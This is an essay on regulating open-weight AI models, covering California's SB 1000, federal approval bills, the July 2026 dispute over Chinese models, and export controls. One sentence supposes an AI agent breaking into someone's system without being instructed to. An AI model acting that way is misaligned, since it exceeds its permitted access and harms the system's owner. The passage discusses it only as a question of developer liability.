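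| The licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Within 96 hours of a notice, repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and report which |
| If the licensee does nothing | Public lawyers could ask a court to stop it | The developer reports it to the state's Attorney General |

If a developer learns at noon on a Monday that a design company has deleted the labelling step from its image model, the developer has until noon on Thursday to act. If it sends a notice at that deadline, the company has until noon the following Monday to restore the labels or stop using the model. Anyone who breaks the Act risks a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and for developers each day counts as a separate violation.

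This procedure suits known customers, but a developer that publishes weights usually doesn't know who has them. The Act requires the developer to act only when it knows that an "identifiable" licensee has broken the rules. It has no duty to look for such licensees, so it may never have to send a notice. Even if it does end someone's permission, it cannot delete that person's copy of the weights.

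### Whether a developer can revoke an open-source licence

The draft of SB 1000 still included compulsory licence termination while the legislature was debating it. The bill passed the Senate 33–1, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) listed no opposition in mid-June. Later that month, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that open-source licences are meant to be permanent. A company that builds a product on an Apache 2.0 model relies on nobody being able to withdraw the licence. The coalition proposed requiring developers only to inform the people who use their models.

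In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy. He pointed out that the GPL already ends for anyone who breaks its terms, and that permissive licences let a distributor add terms. He added that GitHub had not named any model that the law would keep off the market.

Kühn is right that a developer could add a labelling duty to the MIT licence, but the result would probably not be an open-source licence, because users could no longer freely change the model. The developer also couldn't add the duty to copies people already hold under the plain MIT licence. The final law avoids the problem by letting developers send a notice instead of ending the licence, which is close to what GitHub's coalition wanted.

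SB 1000 also makes the licence less important. Someone who fine-tunes an image model and publishes the result now probably counts as a provider, however few users they have, and has to meet the Act's labelling duties. California can therefore act against them even if they never accepted a licence, though it still has to find them. A hobbyist in another country may also never have heard of the Act.

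### Sites that host weights

From 1 January 2027, a site that offers weights for download must not "knowingly" make available a system that lacks the required labels. The technology blog The Build warned in August that removing the million-user threshold would extend this duty from the models of perhaps a dozen companies to every hobbyist's fine-tuned image generator. It expected lawyers for such sites to recommend adding filters, blocking visitors from California, or asking uploaders to vouch for their models. A site that never checks its models might face less legal risk than one that does, because the rule applies only if the site knows the labels are missing.

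The Act requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as technically feasible. Labels on the output of open-weight models are easy to remove, so The Build concluded that either the feasibility clause exempts open-weight models or nobody may publish them in California. The first reading seems more likely, because the legislature wrote a separate rule for sites that host weights and presumably expected some of them to continue, but a volunteer without a lawyer may not want to rely on it.

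### Government approval before a release

A government can prevent copies of model weights from spreading by acting before the weights are published. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to respond.

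Members of Congress now want the government to have stronger powers over AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. None of them is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

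| Proposal | Who tests the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet the government's safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

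Any of these would let someone outside the company stop a release. No outsider had that power when OpenAI published gpt-oss or when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. For open weights, the regulator would have to use that power before publication. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but an order issued the day after a release could only stop the developer from supplying more copies.

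Most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. The delay matters especially for open-weight models. If they still trail closed models in hacking by only a few months, they could match the best closed models of late 2026 long before the tests began.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help the owner of a system that an AI agent broke into without being instructed to. It would probably do less for a woman whose photograph was altered by a nudify website, because the website's operator intended the model to do that.

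A Chinese laboratory can publish weights from China without permission from the Commerce Department. Congress could respond by forbidding American companies to host unapproved models, but this would revive a dispute that divided the industry in July 2026.

### The July 2026 argument over Chinese models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models by distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and another idea was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

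Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. The signatories made the familiar points about competition and customers' control over the models they use, and also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They conceded that a developer loses control of released weights, but asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

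Many of the signatories would profit from wide use of open models. Nvidia sells chips for running them, and several of the smaller companies are in the business of hosting them. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because only days before, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as both favouring closer scrutiny. OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but did so over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not sign.

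Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position on 27 July. In the statement, which Anthropic published, he denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would not stop attackers, he argued, because these "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three other measures:

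- tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against distillation on an industrial scale
- compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not about defence. He expects biology to favour attackers, because someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants each model tested before release to settle such questions.

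Critics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser, warned of regulatory capture, where large companies favour safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd for an industry that had trained on other people's books to complain when others trained on its output. It also said that, because Anthropic sells models to the American government, the company's argument about China is about which state should have powerful AI rather than about safety.

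The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company protested that other models could do the same things. The letter's signatories made a similar point in July. But Amodei used much the same reasoning against a ban on Chinese models, so he was fairly consistent on that question. The criticism is stronger against compulsory testing, because an equally capable model may already have been published in another country when a model fails a test in America.

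The letter makes a good case against a ban and a much weaker one against testing. Tech Policy Press similarly called a ban "a terrible idea" but argued that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Other proposals try to make American models more attractive. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported in September on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed legal protection for American developers who publish weights.

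### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what people may send or disclose to foreigners. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied these controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access, even one living in the United States. It couldn't check every customer's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

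The order worked, though rather crudely, because Anthropic ran the models itself. Anthropic could not have withdrawn published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the places that a model or its ingredients must pass through.

| Where a government can act | What it can limit | What it misses |
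|---|---|---|
| Sales of chips and chipmaking equipment | How much computing a foreign developer has | Smuggled chips and those made abroad |
| A developer, before publication | Whether the weights come out | Developers in other countries |
| A hosted service | Who can use the model | Similar models elsewhere |
| Sites and cloud companies that offer the weights | How easily people find and run the model | Foreign sites and private copies |

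Export controls also do not restrict imports. The American government can use them to keep American chips from a Chinese laboratory, but it would need a different tool, such as sanctions or rules for sites that host model weights, to stop Americans from downloading the laboratory's finished model.

Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse, because a fraudster in Ohio who downloads an American model and cheats people in Texas has exported nothing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping controls that fail in their purpose and relying more on the companies that provide access to models. Duties on those companies would not reach people who run a model on their own machines.

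### Licences that exclude a region

Developers can also exclude a region themselves. When Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, its terms did not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there. All the Llama 4 models were multimodal, so the exclusion covered all of them. People in the EU could still use products that other companies had built with the models.

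A bank in Lyon whose lawyers read this term would probably choose another model, but a hobbyist there could still download a copy uploaded elsewhere. If Meta tried to stop him, it would face the usual doubts about its copyright.

A licence term that excludes a region can free the developer from that region's laws, but the European Commission expects the term to exclude use as well as distribution. Meta allowed Europeans to use finished products built on its models, so its term might not meet that expectation. If many developers wrote stricter exclusions to avoid regulation, European researchers would have fewer models to examine and European companies would have fewer to build on.

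### Who would bear the cost of restrictions

The security argument for restrictions depends on the kind of harm. Software makers can often repair a flaw within days of learning of it, so wide access to a model that finds flaws, such as GLM-5.3, may help defenders if they get it early enough and have the staff to act on its findings. Nobody can repair human bodies in the same way, so Amodei's example of a virus is a better reason to withhold a model than most hacking examples. Tests for particular dangers would account for this difference better than a rule for all open weights, which would ignore it.

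Restrictions on publication may also conflict with free expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that it protects weights too, although nobody can read weights to exchange ideas as programmers do with source code. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no human author, a developer will also find it harder to call them its own speech. A ban on explaining how a model works would be much easier to challenge than a ban on sharing its weights.

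Sacks's warning about competition applies most clearly to approval rules. A company that sells a hosted model can recover the cost of a long evaluation from its customers, while a developer that gives its weights away may have no income from the model. Amodei suggests exempting less capable models, which would protect most universities and start-ups. A non-profit laboratory that wanted to publish a very capable model would still have to cover the cost of the tests, unless the government paid for them.

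Countries that cannot afford to train large models have more at stake than the companies that signed the letter. Just Security points out that most governments and universities will never build such a model from scratch, and many will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models. This is a good argument against restricting American releases. It is a weaker argument against banning Chinese models inside the United States, because a ministry in Nairobi could still download them. But if sanctions forced Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models, the ministry would lose the most convenient place to find them.

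Restrictions could also make misuse harder to see. Tech Policy Press warns that broad export controls may push activity into other jurisdictions and leave governments knowing less about where models go. This prediction is plausible because many people use Chinese models through commercial hosts, which can keep records. If American hosts had to drop these models, law-abiding businesses would mostly switch to other models, but a fraudster could move to a host abroad or run the model himself. US investigators would then have no American company to ask for his records.
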